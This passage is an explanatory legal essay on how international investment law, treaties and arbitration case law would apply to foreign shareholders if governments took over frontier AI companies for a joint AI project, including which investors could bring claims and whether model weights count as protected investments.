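# Expropriation of foreign-owned AI companies under international investment law

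## How international law protects foreign investors, and what a joint AI project would take over

International investment law consists of the treaties and custom that govern how a state must treat foreigners' property on its territory. It allows a state to take such property (expropriation) on certain conditions, which in most treaties include a public purpose, equal treatment, fair procedure and compensation. Lawyers worked out these rules in disputes over oilfields, railways and power companies. Some writers now want governments to pool the development of the most capable AI models in one joint project. The companies that build those models today (frontier AI companies) have shareholders in many countries, and some of the foreign shareholders could sue if the project took over their company. Their chances would depend on treaties that mostly predate these companies.

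The host state is the state where the investment is located, and the home state is the state whose nationality the investor holds.

### From diplomatic protection to direct claims

For a long time international law gave foreign investors no right to sue. If a foreign government seized a merchant's warehouse, the merchant could go to that government's courts and, if that failed, ask his home state to take up the claim. When a state brings a claim against another state for a wrong done to its national, this is called diplomatic protection. The International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, traces the idea in its *Draft Articles on Diplomatic Protection with commentaries* (2006) to the Swiss jurist Emmerich de Vattel, who argued in 1758 that whoever mistreats a citizen indirectly injures the citizen's state. In 1924 the Permanent Court of International Justice went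 further in the *Mavrommatis* case and held that a state taking up such a claim "is in reality asserting its own right".

The Commission calls this an exaggerated fiction, but it has practical consequences. Because the claim belongs to the owner's home state, that state decides whether to bring it, how hard to press it and when to drop it. It may drop a good claim for political reasons unrelated to the case, and the owner has no remedy in international law against that decision. As a rule, the owner must also have exhausted remedies in the host state's courts and kept the same nationality from the injury until the home state presents the claim.

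Shareholders are in a weaker position still. In *Barcelona Traction*, decided by the International Court of Justice in 1970, Belgium sued on behalf of Belgian shareholders in a Canadian company that had gone bankrupt in Spain. The Court rejected the claim because a wrong done to a company is for the company's own state to pursue. It was partly concerned that a large company may have shareholders of many nationalities, each of whose governments could otherwise bring a claim. The International Law Commission kept the rule but allowed two exceptions. The shareholders' state may bring a claim if the company has ceased to exist for a reason unrelated to the injury, or if the company's own state caused the injury and had required the company to incorporate there as a precondition for doing business. Separately, shareholders can always complain of an act aimed at their own rights rather than the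 company's.

Investment treaties moved the claim from the home state to the investor. In 1959 Germany and Pakistan signed the first bilateral investment treaty (BIT), an agreement in which two states promise to protect each other's investors. A convention that came into force in 1966 set up the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), the World Bank body that administers many of the resulting cases. Under a typical modern treaty, the host state consents in advance to arbitrate with any investor from the other state. The investor can then sue in its own name without going through its government, a procedure called investor-state arbitration. Once the investor and the host state have consented to ICSID arbitration, the ICSID Convention bars the home state from pursuing the same dispute unless the host state fails to comply with the award.

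There are more than 2,500 investment treaties, according to *Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration* (Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi, 2026). UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, knew of 1,463 claims under such treaties by the end of 2025, at least 56 of them from that year (*Update on investor–State arbitrations*, 2026). The true number is probably higher, since some arbitrations stay confidential. Technology companies account for few of these cases. Lightfoot and colleagues suspect that such companies generally prefer to settle, but they expect more claims as regulation tightens, and they list outright nationalisation among the measures that could lead to one. The technology cases so far range from ride-hailing to 5G networks, and investors have won some of the finished ones and lost others.

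Diplomatic protection still matters because the investment treaty network has large gaps. An investor whose home state has no treaty with the host state depends on its home government to pursue a claim on its behalf.

### What the treaties promise and how a claim proceeds

Treaty wording varies, but the main promises are much the same. The host state may not expropriate an investment without compensation. Expropriation is direct when the state openly transfers the investor's title to itself or someone else, and indirect when the investor keeps title but the state's measures deprive it of substantially all the use, control or value of the investment. Fair and equitable treatment prohibits arbitrary, abusive or unfair conduct, even when the state expropriates nothing. National treatment requires the state to treat a foreign investor no worse than a domestic one in like circumstances, and most-favoured-nation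 treatment requires it to treat that investor no worse than investors from any third country. Full protection and security requires the state to guard the investment, above all against physical harm. Some treaties also bar states from demanding technology transfer as a condition of investing.

An investor begins a claim by giving notice of the dispute in a letter to the host state. Most treaties then set a waiting period, often of about six months, in which the two sides are meant to negotiate. Tribunals have disagreed about whether a claim filed before this period ends must fail.

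If talks fail, the investor files for arbitration under one of the sets of rules the treaty offers, most often ICSID's. According to HSF Kramer's *ICSID caseload statistics 2026 key trends and insights* (2026), ICSID had registered 1,118 cases by 30 June 2026, and 62% of the 60 new cases in its latest financial year were brought under BITs. Usually each side appoints one arbitrator, and the parties or an appointing authority choose a third, who presides.

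The tribunal must then establish that it has jurisdiction, the power to hear the case. The claimant must have the right nationality and an "investment" within the meaning of the treaty, and that investment must be in the territory of the host state. Lightfoot and colleagues expect the investment and territory requirements to give technology companies particular trouble, since a company can serve a country's users from servers somewhere else. Many claims end at this stage. If the claim survives, the tribunal considers liability, meaning whether the state broke a promise in the treaty and whether it has a defence. Damages come after that, and the two sides' valuation experts may be billions of dollars apart.

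The process ends in an award, normally several years after the letter. The award nearly always orders the state to pay money rather than return the property. There is no ordinary appeal. States that belong to the ICSID Convention must enforce an ICSID award much as they would a judgment of their own courts. Investors enforce other awards through national courts under the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty on the recognition of arbitral awards.

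### What the joint-project proposals say about existing companies

Proposals for a joint project differ on most points, but in all of them several states set up one body by treaty, give it a monopoly or near-monopoly on the most advanced AI, and forbid everyone else from competing with it.

An early version came from Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Their consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would require cloud-computing providers to block any outside training run above a threshold, with a suggested limit of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, could continue. The paper covers background checks and non-compete clauses for the scientists, and even suggests Singapore as a possible site, but it does not address whether the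 companies already building advanced models would be bought or seized, or whether their owners would be compensated. This may be because it sets aside political feasibility and the legislation that a ban would need. The ban alone would hit those companies hard. Their owners would keep their shares, and the companies would keep their offices and chips, but all of these would be worth much less if the companies could not train their next models.

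Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is far more concrete and includes a draft treaty. Forethought, a research organisation, models the project on Intelsat, the intergovernmental body that ran the first global satellite network. The project would have nine founding states, and the United States would hold 52% of the votes. Members would allow training runs above 10²⁷ operations only with the project's approval. The project would contract the work out to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. It would own the resulting models. Companies could buy non-voting equity that carries a share of the profits.

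Existing companies could therefore take part in this plan as contractors and passive investors. The draft does not provide for buying out their shareholders, and it does not cover a company that fails to win the contract and then cannot continue alone because of the cap on training. That company's owners would have the same complaint as the owners under MAGIC.

The closest thing to a joint AI project that governments have announced is a European research laboratory. Seven states (Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland) and the European Commission are pooling public computing capacity and private investment to create it, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that it has more than €1 billion in initial funding and should start work in the second quarter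 of 2027. The laboratory is new and its investors are willing, so no company has been expropriated to create it.

As of December 2026, no government has taken over a frontier AI company, alone or with others, but the idea is being discussed. In June, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that Donald Trump was becoming more open to partial government ownership, a position he shared with Senator Bernie Sanders. At the end of October, Ackerman (2026) argued for full government ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*.

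### Three ways to absorb a company

Since there is no real takeover to examine, a hypothetical one has to serve. The figures are illustrative and describe no actual company.

- States A and B found a joint project, P, by treaty.
- Company L, a frontier AI company incorporated in A, is worth $800 billion.
- A fund from state C owns 5% of L, a stake worth $40 billion. C has an investment treaty with A.
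- A fund from state D owns another 5%, also worth $40 billion. D has no investment treaty with A.
- L owns a research subsidiary in B worth $20 billion.

The most open way to absorb L is to transfer its shares. A passes a law that makes P the owner of every share, and the two funds lose title to their stakes the same day. L keeps its staff, chips and customers. It also still owns its subsidiary, so P gains control of that too without B having to do anything. This is simple for the governments, but it is clearly direct expropriation. There would be little dispute that a taking had occurred, and the argument would be over whether it was lawful and what A owed.

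A could instead transfer L's assets to P, which would receive the contracts, the chips and the model weights (the numbers that encode a trained AI model, which can be copied like any file). L would lose title to these assets. Each fund would keep its 5% stake in L, but the stake would lose value because L would be a shell company. The subsidiary's laboratories and computers are in B, beyond the reach of A's law, so B would have to take them itself.

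The remaining way is a government order that gives P control without transferring any titles. L's shareholders keep their shares, but P decides which models L trains, who may use them and when they are released. Governments already have some of the powers this would require. The US Defense Production Act lets the executive compel companies to accept contracts for national defence, and *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) points to it as a possible basis for bringing AI development under a single government project. The Dutch government took powers over decisions at the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia in 2025, and the British government took control of operations at British Steel, also Chinese-owned. Neither government took the company's shares at first.

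An order is probably the most likely of the three, at least in the United States. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay from mid-2026, places formal seizure at the far end of a continuum that starts with reporting duties and runs through government control over access and release. A direct takeover would raise questions of compensation, intellectual property and constitutional law that no government could settle quickly. The essay's main example is a dispute over Anthropic's model Fable 5, in which the US government temporarily restricted access to the model while the company remained entirely privately owned. An order is also the hardest of the three for an investor to challenge, because the investor has to show that control through an order amounts to a taking.

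C's fund could bring a treaty claim against A in its own name whichever method A chose, though it would have to prove more under some methods than others. Its claim would be very large. UNCTAD's *Recent trends in investor–State arbitration cases* (2025) counted 1,401 known cases, and investors sought more than $1 billion in only 143 of them.

D's fund would have to rely on diplomatic protection, and whether D can bring a claim could depend on whether A takes the fund's shares in L or L's assets. If A takes the shares, it takes the fund's own property, and D may bring a claim once the fund has been through A's courts. If A takes the assets, the injured party is L. Because L is a company of A, the state entitled to protect it is A, the same state that injured it. D could still claim if it showed that A had required L to incorporate there as a precondition for doing business, but that is hard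 to show for a company whose founders simply set it up in their home country. Three of the judges in *Barcelona Traction* would have let the shareholders' state claim against the company's own state even without such a requirement. Three others firmly disagreed, and in 2006 the International Law Commission adopted the narrower exception.

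## Which foreign shareholders of AI companies could bring a claim

An investment treaty protects foreign investors only if their home state signed it. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has foreign shareholders with and without such protection. GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves, helped lead the company's $65 billion funding round in May 2026 (Anthropic 2026). The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), a sovereign wealth fund, also invested in the round, according to Darasha of the news site Zawya. If the US government seized Anthropic, GIC could start an arbitration against the United States under the US-Singapore trade agreement, but QIA could not, because the United States has no investment treaty with Qatar.

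### Who counts as an investor

An individual counts as an investor of a state if they are a national under that state's law. The ICSID Convention excludes dual nationals who also hold the host state's nationality, while US trade agreements generally treat dual nationals as nationals only of the state of their dominant and effective nationality. A Singaporean engineer who received shares from an American AI company is in principle as much an investor as GIC is, at least until she becomes a US citizen. But arbitration costs each side millions of dollars, so in practice she would have to bring a claim jointly with others.

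Most treaties give a company the nationality of the country where it is incorporated. Some also require a head office or real business there. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists Delaware as its place of incorporation. Anthropic is therefore an American company and cannot normally bring a treaty claim against the United States, however many foreigners own its shares.

Tribunals seldom consider who controls a company when its place of incorporation already makes it foreign. In *Tokios Tokelės v Ukraine* (2004), Ukrainians owned 99% of a Lithuanian publisher, and the tribunal still let the publisher sue Ukraine as a Lithuanian investor. The tribunal's president, Prosper Weil, dissented because he thought the ICSID Convention was never meant for disputes between a state and its own citizens.

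It is harder to tell whether a fund can bring a claim, because the people who manage the money often do not own it. In *Blue Bank v Venezuela* (2017), a Barbados company sued over assets that it held as a trustee, and the tribunal dismissed the claim because the assets were not the company's own investment. GIC could face a similar objection because it manages money that belongs to the government of Singapore, whereas Temasek, Singapore's other large state investor, owns its portfolio. The objection would probably fail under the US-Singapore agreement, which allows each government to be an investor itself.

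A fund with outside backers may have too many possible claimants. MGX, a technology investor based in Abu Dhabi, raised $49 billion in 2026 for a fund that attracted interest from investors in the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe (Nagraj, 2026, *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund*). The fund's nationality decides whether the fund itself can sue. But some treaties protect assets that an investor owns indirectly, so a Singaporean backer might argue that its share of the fund is an indirect holding in any American companies the fund has bought.

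### Holdings and treaties compared

Among the large foreign shareholders in American AI developers, GIC is the best placed to bring a claim. GIC (2026) announced in February that it had led an Anthropic funding round. By October it had invested more than $4.5 billion and owned about 1% of the company, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026). Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026) put the company's value at $1.5 trillion, which makes a 1% stake worth about $15 billion. GIC plans to keep its shares (Chong, *‘IPO and beyond’*, 2026). Temasek also took part in Anthropic's May funding round, but Anthropic did not disclose the amount it invested.

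South Korean companies have similar rights because the trade agreement between South Korea and the United States allows investor claims. The South Korean memory chip makers Samsung and SK hynix also joined the May round.

Several larger shareholders have no such right. SoftBank of Japan has invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI for roughly 13% of the company, a stake it values at $99.6 billion (Singh, 2026, *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?*). MGX owns stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and QIA has invested in Anthropic and xAI (Semafor, 2026, *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic*). MGX's Anthropic stake is probably bigger than GIC's, since Varghese (2026), in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, puts the gain on it alone at $20 billion.

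The American company Alphabet owns all of Google DeepMind, whose main research base is in London. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML bought about 11% of the French developer Mistral for €1.3 billion in September 2025. Mistral's other shareholders include American venture funds such as Andreessen Horowitz and General Catalyst. Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so investors from almost anywhere can buy their shares. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority was one of the main buyers in MiniMax's listing.

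| Investor and home state | Holding | Host state | Can the investor sue under a treaty? | Can the home state sue? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GIC, Singapore | About 1% of Anthropic | United States | Yes, trade agreement in force since 2004 | Yes, under the same agreement |
| Temasek, Singapore | Anthropic, size not published | United States | Yes, same agreement | Yes, under the same agreement |
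| Samsung and SK hynix, South Korea | Anthropic, size not published | United States | Yes, trade agreement in force since 2012 | Yes, under the same agreement |
| SoftBank, Japan | About 13% of OpenAI | United States | No | Yes, 1953 friendship treaty |
| MGX, UAE | Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI | United States | No | Only if the United States agrees |
| QIA, Qatar | Anthropic and xAI | United States | No | Only if the United States agrees |
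| Alphabet, United States | All of Google DeepMind | Britain | No | Only if Britain agrees |
| ASML, Netherlands | About 11% of Mistral (2025) | France | No | Only under EU law |
| American venture funds | Mistral | France | No | Yes, 1959 convention |
| Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, UAE | MiniMax | China | Partly, 1993 BIT | Yes, under the same treaty |
| American shareholders | Zhipu and MiniMax | China | No | Only if China agrees |

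Among the countries whose investors hold the largest known foreign stakes in American AI developers, Singapore and South Korea have agreements with the United States that allow investors to bring claims, but Japan, the UAE and Qatar do not. Britain, France, Germany and China also have no such agreement.

This pattern comes from the history of American treaty-making. The United States has about forty BITs in force, most of them with countries from which it expected little investment. It also negotiated with countries likely to invest more, but never completed those agreements. It signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership, which would have covered Japan, but withdrew in 2017. Its talks on a trade agreement with the European Union and a BIT with China stalled at about the same time. Brookfield, a Canadian group that joined Anthropic's May round, could have sued under the North American Free Trade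 Agreement, but the agreement that replaced it in 2020 dropped investor claims between Canada and the United States.

ASML has no treaty to claim under because France and the Netherlands never concluded a BIT, and EU states have in any case agreed to end investor claims against one another.

A shareholder marked "no" in the table still has other legal remedies. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires just compensation when the federal government takes private property, and the Supreme Court held in *Russian Volunteer Fleet v United States* (1931) that this protects friendly foreigners. MGX could sue in the American courts on that basis. Alphabet could sue in the British courts and then apply to the European Court of Human Rights, which accepts complaints about property from companies of any nationality. But these investors lack a tribunal that the host state's legislature cannot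 overrule and whose award they can enforce in other countries.

### Friendship treaties and claims between states

Before BITs, the United States protected its citizens' businesses abroad through treaties of friendship, commerce and navigation. The relevant ones date mostly from the 1950s, including those with Japan (1953), West Germany (1954) and the Netherlands (1956). A 1959 convention with France serves the same purpose. These treaties cover shipping, customs and the right to live and trade in the other country, and they also protect property. The treaty with Japan bars each state from taking the property of the other's nationals and companies except for a public purpose and with "the prompt payment of just compensation".

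An investor cannot start an arbitration under these treaties, but if diplomacy fails, its home state can take the dispute to the International Court of Justice. This is a considerable advantage over ordinary diplomatic protection, because the Court can hear a case only if both states have consented, and the treaties provide that consent. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s, when Nicaragua was suing it. The UAE could therefore raise MGX's complaint with the US government but could not bring it before the Court without US agreement. Japan could bring a case for SoftBank because it has such a treaty with the United States.

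Iran has shown that such a claim can succeed against the United States. In 2016 it sued at the International Court of Justice under a 1955 treaty of amity, after American courts had let victims of terrorism collect damages from the assets of Iranian companies. Almost seven years later, in 2023, the Court ruled that the United States had expropriated assets of some of those companies and owed compensation. The United States had given notice in 2018 and left the treaty a year later, but this did not affect the case already under way. The US treaty with Japan also allows either side to leave on a year's notice.

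In the *ELSI* case (1989) the Court held that an investor must exhaust local remedies before its home state sues under a friendship treaty, even if the treaty doesn't mention this requirement. SoftBank would therefore first have to go through the American courts, which could take years. It also holds part of its stake indirectly. According to 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026), a Chinese business report, SoftBank made its latest $30 billion investment through its Vision Fund 2, a partnership organised in Jersey. Several friendship treaties promise compensation for interests that foreigners hold indirectly in the property taken, and Japan would need to rely on such wording. The Japanese government would also have to decide that SoftBank's loss justified suing its main military ally.

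### Minority and stock-market shareholders

Tribunals hearing investment treaty claims have declined to apply the *Barcelona Traction* rule that only a company's own state may bring a claim for harm to the company. In the leading case, *CMS v Argentina*, an American company that owned 29.42% of an Argentine gas pipeline company sued when Argentina froze the pipeline company's tariffs during the financial crisis that began in 2001. Argentina argued that the right to the tariffs belonged to the pipeline company and that a minority shareholder could not claim for their loss.

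In 2003 the tribunal in *CMS v. Argentina* rejected the argument that a minority shareholder could not claim for harm to the company. It reasoned that *Barcelona Traction* concerned only diplomatic protection, and that the treaty between the United States and Argentina listed shares as a kind of investment without requiring a majority. CMS eventually won $133 million. The International Court of Justice accepted in the *Diallo* case (2007) that treaties now give shareholders this protection, but it found that they had not changed the customary rule. Shareholders in the same company therefore have this remedy only if a treaty covers them.

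The result is less certain under treaties drafted on the American model, including the US-Singapore agreement. These allow an investor to claim on its own behalf for its own loss, or on behalf of a local company that it owns or controls, in which case any damages go to the company. The US government has argued in many cases that a shareholder suing on its own behalf can recover only for direct injuries, such as the seizure of its shares. On this view, a fall in share value caused by harm to the company is the company's loss, and a minority shareholder could not recover it because it does not control the company.

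In *Kappes v Guatemala* (2020), two of the three arbitrators rejected this view and allowed shareholders to claim such losses on their own behalf. The third, Zachary Douglas, dissented because he thought the majority's reading left little purpose for the separate claim on behalf of a company.

This could decide GIC's case. If the United States took GIC's shares in Anthropic, GIC's claim would be direct and the American argument would not apply. If it left the shares alone but took Anthropic's models and chips, or took control by order, GIC would have to persuade a tribunal to follow *Kappes*. GIC could not instead claim in Anthropic's name, because no foreign fund controls Anthropic. According to Anthropic's filing, a company that the seven co-founders organised holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally.

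Since the listing, anyone with a brokerage account can own part of Anthropic. The treaties rarely set a minimum stake, and passive or non-voting shares normally count. A central depository's nominee usually holds American listed shares, so a brokerage customer does not appear on the company's register. Tribunals generally treat the customer as the one entitled to claim, because the customer is the beneficial owner. But many tribunals also require an investment to involve a contribution of money, some duration and some risk. Someone who bought shares a week before the takeover might fail on duration.

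The tribunal in *Enron v Argentina* (2004) allowed Enron to claim for an indirect stake in a pipeline company, but said there must be a cut-off point beyond which a shareholder is too remote to claim. Later tribunals have not agreed on where that point lies. A large number of claimants has not by itself barred a case. In *Abaclat v Argentina* (2011), a majority let about 60,000 Italian holders of Argentine bonds proceed in a single case.

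A host state may also face several claims over one loss. Ronald Lauder, an American businessman, had a stake in a Czech television station through a Dutch company, CME. He sued the Czech Republic under its treaty with the United States, and CME sued under its treaty with the Netherlands. In September 2001 Lauder's tribunal awarded him nothing. Ten days later CME's tribunal found the state liable on much the same facts, and the Czech Republic had to pay about $270 million plus interest.

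### State-owned funds

Many foreign shareholders in AI companies are government-owned, and host states have argued that a government's fund is not an investor. The argument rests on the ICSID Convention, which covers disputes between a state and a national of another state, but not disputes between two states. Aron Broches, the World Bank lawyer who did most to draft the convention, suggested in 1972 that a state-owned company should count as a national unless it is acting as an agent of its government or carrying out an essentially governmental function.

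Tribunals have applied the Broches test generously. In *CSOB v Slovakia* (1999), the Czech state owned about 65% of the bank that was suing, and the dispute arose from the break-up of Czechoslovakia and the bank's move to a market economy. The tribunal accepted that the bank had served government policy. But it judged the bank's acts by their nature rather than their purpose, and held that lending money and selling loans are commercial acts.

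The tribunal in *Beijing Urban v Yemen* (2017) reached the same result. A construction company wholly owned by the Chinese state had a contract to build an airport terminal in Sana'a and said that Yemeni forces drove its workers off the site. Yemen pointed to the Chinese government's control over the company's management and major decisions. The tribunal considered this control irrelevant because the company was working in Yemen as an ordinary contractor that had won the work in a commercial competition.

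Buying a minority stake in an AI company alongside private funds, at the same price, looks at least as commercial as building an airport terminal. A host state could still argue that some state-owned investors are performing governmental functions. Anthropic described GIC as "the manager of Singapore's foreign reserves" when it announced the May round, and managing a country's reserves is arguably a governmental function. The International Court of Justice took a similar view in Iran's case against the United States. It refused to hear the part about Iran's central bank because buying securities as part of a central bank's sovereign functions did not make the bank a "company" under the 1955 treaty. MGX has private backers, but its chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, as Semafor notes.

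GIC can avoid the Broches test more easily, because the US-Singapore agreement expressly covers government-owned enterprises and lets investors arbitrate under rules other than ICSID's. The test comes from the ICSID Convention and need not apply in arbitration under other rules.

### Holding companies in treaty states

An investor from a state with no treaty can buy its shares through a company in a state that has one. Masdar, a renewable energy company then owned by Mubadala, invested in Spanish solar plants this way, through a Dutch cooperative. Mubadala is Abu Dhabi's sovereign fund and one of MGX's two founders. When Spain cut its subsidies, the cooperative sued as a Dutch investor under the Energy Charter Treaty, a multilateral treaty that protects energy investments. Spain objected that the claimant was really an arm of the UAE. The tribunal rejected this objection and awarded the cooperative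 €64.5 million in 2018.

Lightfoot and colleagues warn technology investors that they may be unable to use treaty remedies unless they structure their holdings in advance. MGX, for example, could hold its American shares through a company in Singapore.

Many treaties contain a denial-of-benefits clause, which allows the host state to refuse protection to a company that outsiders own or control and that has no substantial business activities in its supposed home state. Under the clause in the US-Singapore agreement, a Singapore company with an office, staff and several investments to manage would probably be safe, but a company with only a registered address would not. In *Pac Rim v El Salvador* (2012), a Canadian mining group had moved a subsidiary from the Cayman Islands to Nevada to gain access to El Salvador's trade agreement with the United States. The subsidiary's claim under the agreement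 failed because it did nothing in Nevada except hold shares. The tribunal allowed El Salvador to invoke the clause after the arbitration had begun, though tribunals under the Energy Charter Treaty have often insisted on earlier notice.

Even a company with real business can lose its claim if it restructures too late. Australia announced in April 2010 that it would require plain packaging for cigarettes. In February 2011 the tobacco group Philip Morris transferred its Australian business to its Hong Kong subsidiary, Philip Morris Asia, which sued later that year under the treaty between Hong Kong and Australia. The tribunal dismissed the case in 2015 as an abuse of rights because Philip Morris had restructured mainly to sue over a law it could foresee. Under the tribunal's test, an investor may not restructure to gain treaty protection once there is a reasonable prospect of a specific measure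 that could lead to a claim.

An investor that restructures before a dispute arises has a strong basis for bringing a treaty claim. ExxonMobil put its Venezuelan oil projects under a Dutch company in 2005 and 2006, and Venezuela nationalised the projects in 2007. In *Mobil v Venezuela* (2010), the tribunal called the restructuring legitimate as protection against future disputes, but refused to hear complaints about royalty and tax increases that were already in dispute when ExxonMobil restructured.

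An investor in an American AI company is now somewhere between these two cases. Politicians and commentators have discussed public ownership since the summer of 2026, but no government has announced a measure against a named company. General talk of nationalisation is probably not the kind of specific measure the Philip Morris tribunal meant, but a bill or a signed treaty for a joint project probably would be. Anything in between, such as a leaked negotiating text, could be argued either way.

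### Treaties limited to the amount of compensation

Even a treaty that allows investor claims may allow very few. In treaties signed before 1998, China generally agreed to arbitrate only disputes over the "amount of compensation" for expropriation. Many of these treaties are still in force, including those with Britain and the UAE. An investor can clearly use them to arbitrate compensation when a state openly takes a company and offers too little, but if the state denies taking anything, it is unclear whether the tribunal can first decide whether an expropriation occurred.

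Tribunals have split on whether treaty wording about compensation disputes also lets them decide if an expropriation occurred. Wolters Kluwer's *The British Steel Takeover and the UK-China Bilateral Investment Treaty* sets out the four main cases. Tza Yap Shum, a Chinese investor in a Peruvian fishmeal company, sued Peru after its tax authority froze the company's bank accounts. In 2009 the tribunal held that it could decide whether this was an expropriation. The Beijing Urban tribunal reached the same conclusion in 2017, holding that the words on compensation must "be read to include disputes relating to whether or not an expropriation has occurred".

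The practical argument for the broad reading is that the narrow one leaves the clause almost useless, because a state could avoid arbitration by denying the expropriation. Under some treaties, an investor that asks the local courts to decide whether an expropriation occurred also gives up its right to arbitrate.

The tribunal in *Beijing Shougang v Mongolia*, a dispute over a cancelled mining licence, took the opposite view a month after *Beijing Urban*. It read the clause literally and held that it could decide only the amount of compensation. It reasoned that the clause still had a use, because an investor could arbitrate the amount once the state had formally proclaimed an expropriation or a court had found one. In *AsiaPhos v China* (2023), two Singaporean companies that had lost phosphate mines in Sichuan failed for much the same reason. Stanimir Alexandrov, the arbitrator they had appointed,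 dissented.

Differences in wording explain some of the disagreement. The treaties in *Beijing Shougang* and *AsiaPhos* separately allow the host state's courts to hear investment disputes in general, and the tribunals took this to mean that those courts should decide liability. Wolters Kluwer points out that the treaty between Britain and China has no such provision, which could favour the Chinese owner of British Steel if it sued. But wording does not explain all of the disagreement. The Peruvian treaty has nearly the same arbitration clause as the Mongolian one, and in 2016 Singapore's highest court adopted the broad reading for China's similar treaty with Laos.

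The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority therefore could not be sure that a tribunal would hear its claim if China took control of MiniMax without taking the fund's shares. If China took the shares by law, both lines of cases would let the fund arbitrate the amount of compensation. Singaporean investors in China are better off than the AsiaPhos result suggests, because a 2009 agreement between China and the South-East Asian states also lets investors arbitrate whether an expropriation occurred.

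### What this means for the shareholders of L

If A transfers all the shares in L, the hypothetical AI company, to the joint project, the fund from C can bring a direct claim over its whole $40 billion stake under almost any treaty. If A takes only L's assets, or takes control of L by order, the wording of the treaty matters much more. Under a treaty based on the American model, A would argue that the loss belongs to L. Under an early Chinese treaty, A would argue that the tribunal cannot decide whether an expropriation took place. Whether C's government owns the fund makes little difference.

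The fund from D has to rely on D, which could take A to the International Court of Justice if the two countries have a friendship treaty, as Japan could for SoftBank. Without one, D can only negotiate, unless A agrees to go to court. The fund could improve its position by moving its shares to a company with real business in C, but it would have to move them before there was a reasonable prospect of the takeover. Once A and B have signed the treaty that founds the project, it is almost certainly too late.

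The two funds' positions can be reversed when it comes to L's $20 billion subsidiary in B. Suppose A takes L's assets at home and B takes the subsidiary. L is worth $800 billion including the subsidiary, so about $1 billion of each fund's $40 billion stake depends on the subsidiary. C's treaty with A does not cover what B does on its own territory, so the fund from C needs a treaty between C and B that protects indirect holdings to recover that $1 billion. If only D has such a treaty with B, the fund from D can sue B for its $1 billion, though it cannot bring an arbitration against A for the other $39 billion. A fund from the UAE could be in this position, since the UAE has no investment treaty with the United States but has had one with Britain since the 1990s.

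L is the natural claimant against B, but it would need an investment treaty between A and B. If A were the United States and B were Britain, there would be no such treaty. L would also need directors willing to sue B, a partner of the government that had just taken the rest of the company. If L did sue for the full $20 billion, B would object to also paying either fund for its share of the same loss.

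## Which parts of an AI company count as protected property

Practically all investment treaties list shares as investments, so a foreign fund covered by such a treaty is protected through its stake in an AI company. The company has more to prove if it sues another state over a subsidiary there, because it has to show that what it has in that state counts as an investment. The definition of property also affects the fund indirectly. If the law does not treat model weights as property, the company's home state can take them and argue that the company has lost nothing it owned.

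### The treaty definition and the Salini criteria

Most treaties define investment with a broad, open-ended list of assets. Germany's 2008 model treaty covers "every kind of asset", as Lightfoot and colleagues note, and typical lists include land, movable property, loans, contractual rights and intellectual property. American treaties cover every asset that has "the characteristics of an investment", such as a commitment of capital, an expectation of profit or some risk. A few treaties, including the one between Mexico and China, have a closed list, which makes it harder for an unfamiliar asset to qualify.

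An investor that brings a claim at ICSID must also have an "investment" under the ICSID Convention, which does not define the term. Many tribunals start from *Salini v Morocco* (2001). The tribunal in that case looked for the contribution, duration and risk that many tribunals require of shareholders, and also for a contribution to the host state's development. Tribunals disagree about how strictly to apply these criteria, and those outside ICSID often leave out the development criterion.

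Model weights may meet the duration requirement even if the developer replaces them within months, because tribunals usually look at the investor's operation as a whole. The *Salini* tribunal had a minimum of two to five years in mind, and L has spent years building up its research, computers and customers at considerable risk. The weights are one product of that operation. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in International Investment Law* (McLaughlin, 2023) traces the whole-operation approach to *Holiday Inns v Morocco* in the 1970s. McLaughlin thinks an investor may have to show that the AI is itself an investment only when the dispute is about the AI alone.

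### Computers and contracts

Chips and data centres are ordinary physical property, and the main question is who owns them. AI developers rent much of their computing power from cloud companies. If a state took over a data centre that a developer rents, the cloud company would lose the building and the chips, and the developer would lose its contract. The contract could count as an investment, as the physical property could, because treaties commonly list contractual rights and a cloud contract may run for years.

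An order for chips that have not yet arrived is less likely to be protected, because tribunals tend to treat a one-off sale as trade rather than investment. In *Joy Mining v Egypt* (2004), a British company had sold mining equipment to an Egyptian state body and wanted its bank guarantees released. The tribunal held that the guarantees were an ordinary feature of a sales contract and not an investment.

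### Code, weights and training data

Tribunals have accepted intellectual property as an investment in the few cases where it was central. *Eli Lilly v Canada* concerned two drug patents that Canadian courts had declared invalid. The tribunal treated the dispute as one about an investment, but rejected the claim in 2017 because Eli Lilly had not shown a dramatic change in Canadian patent law. In *Philip Morris v Uruguay* (2016), a case about cigarette branding, the tribunal concluded that under Uruguayan law a trademark owner has a right to keep others from using the mark, but no absolute right to use it.

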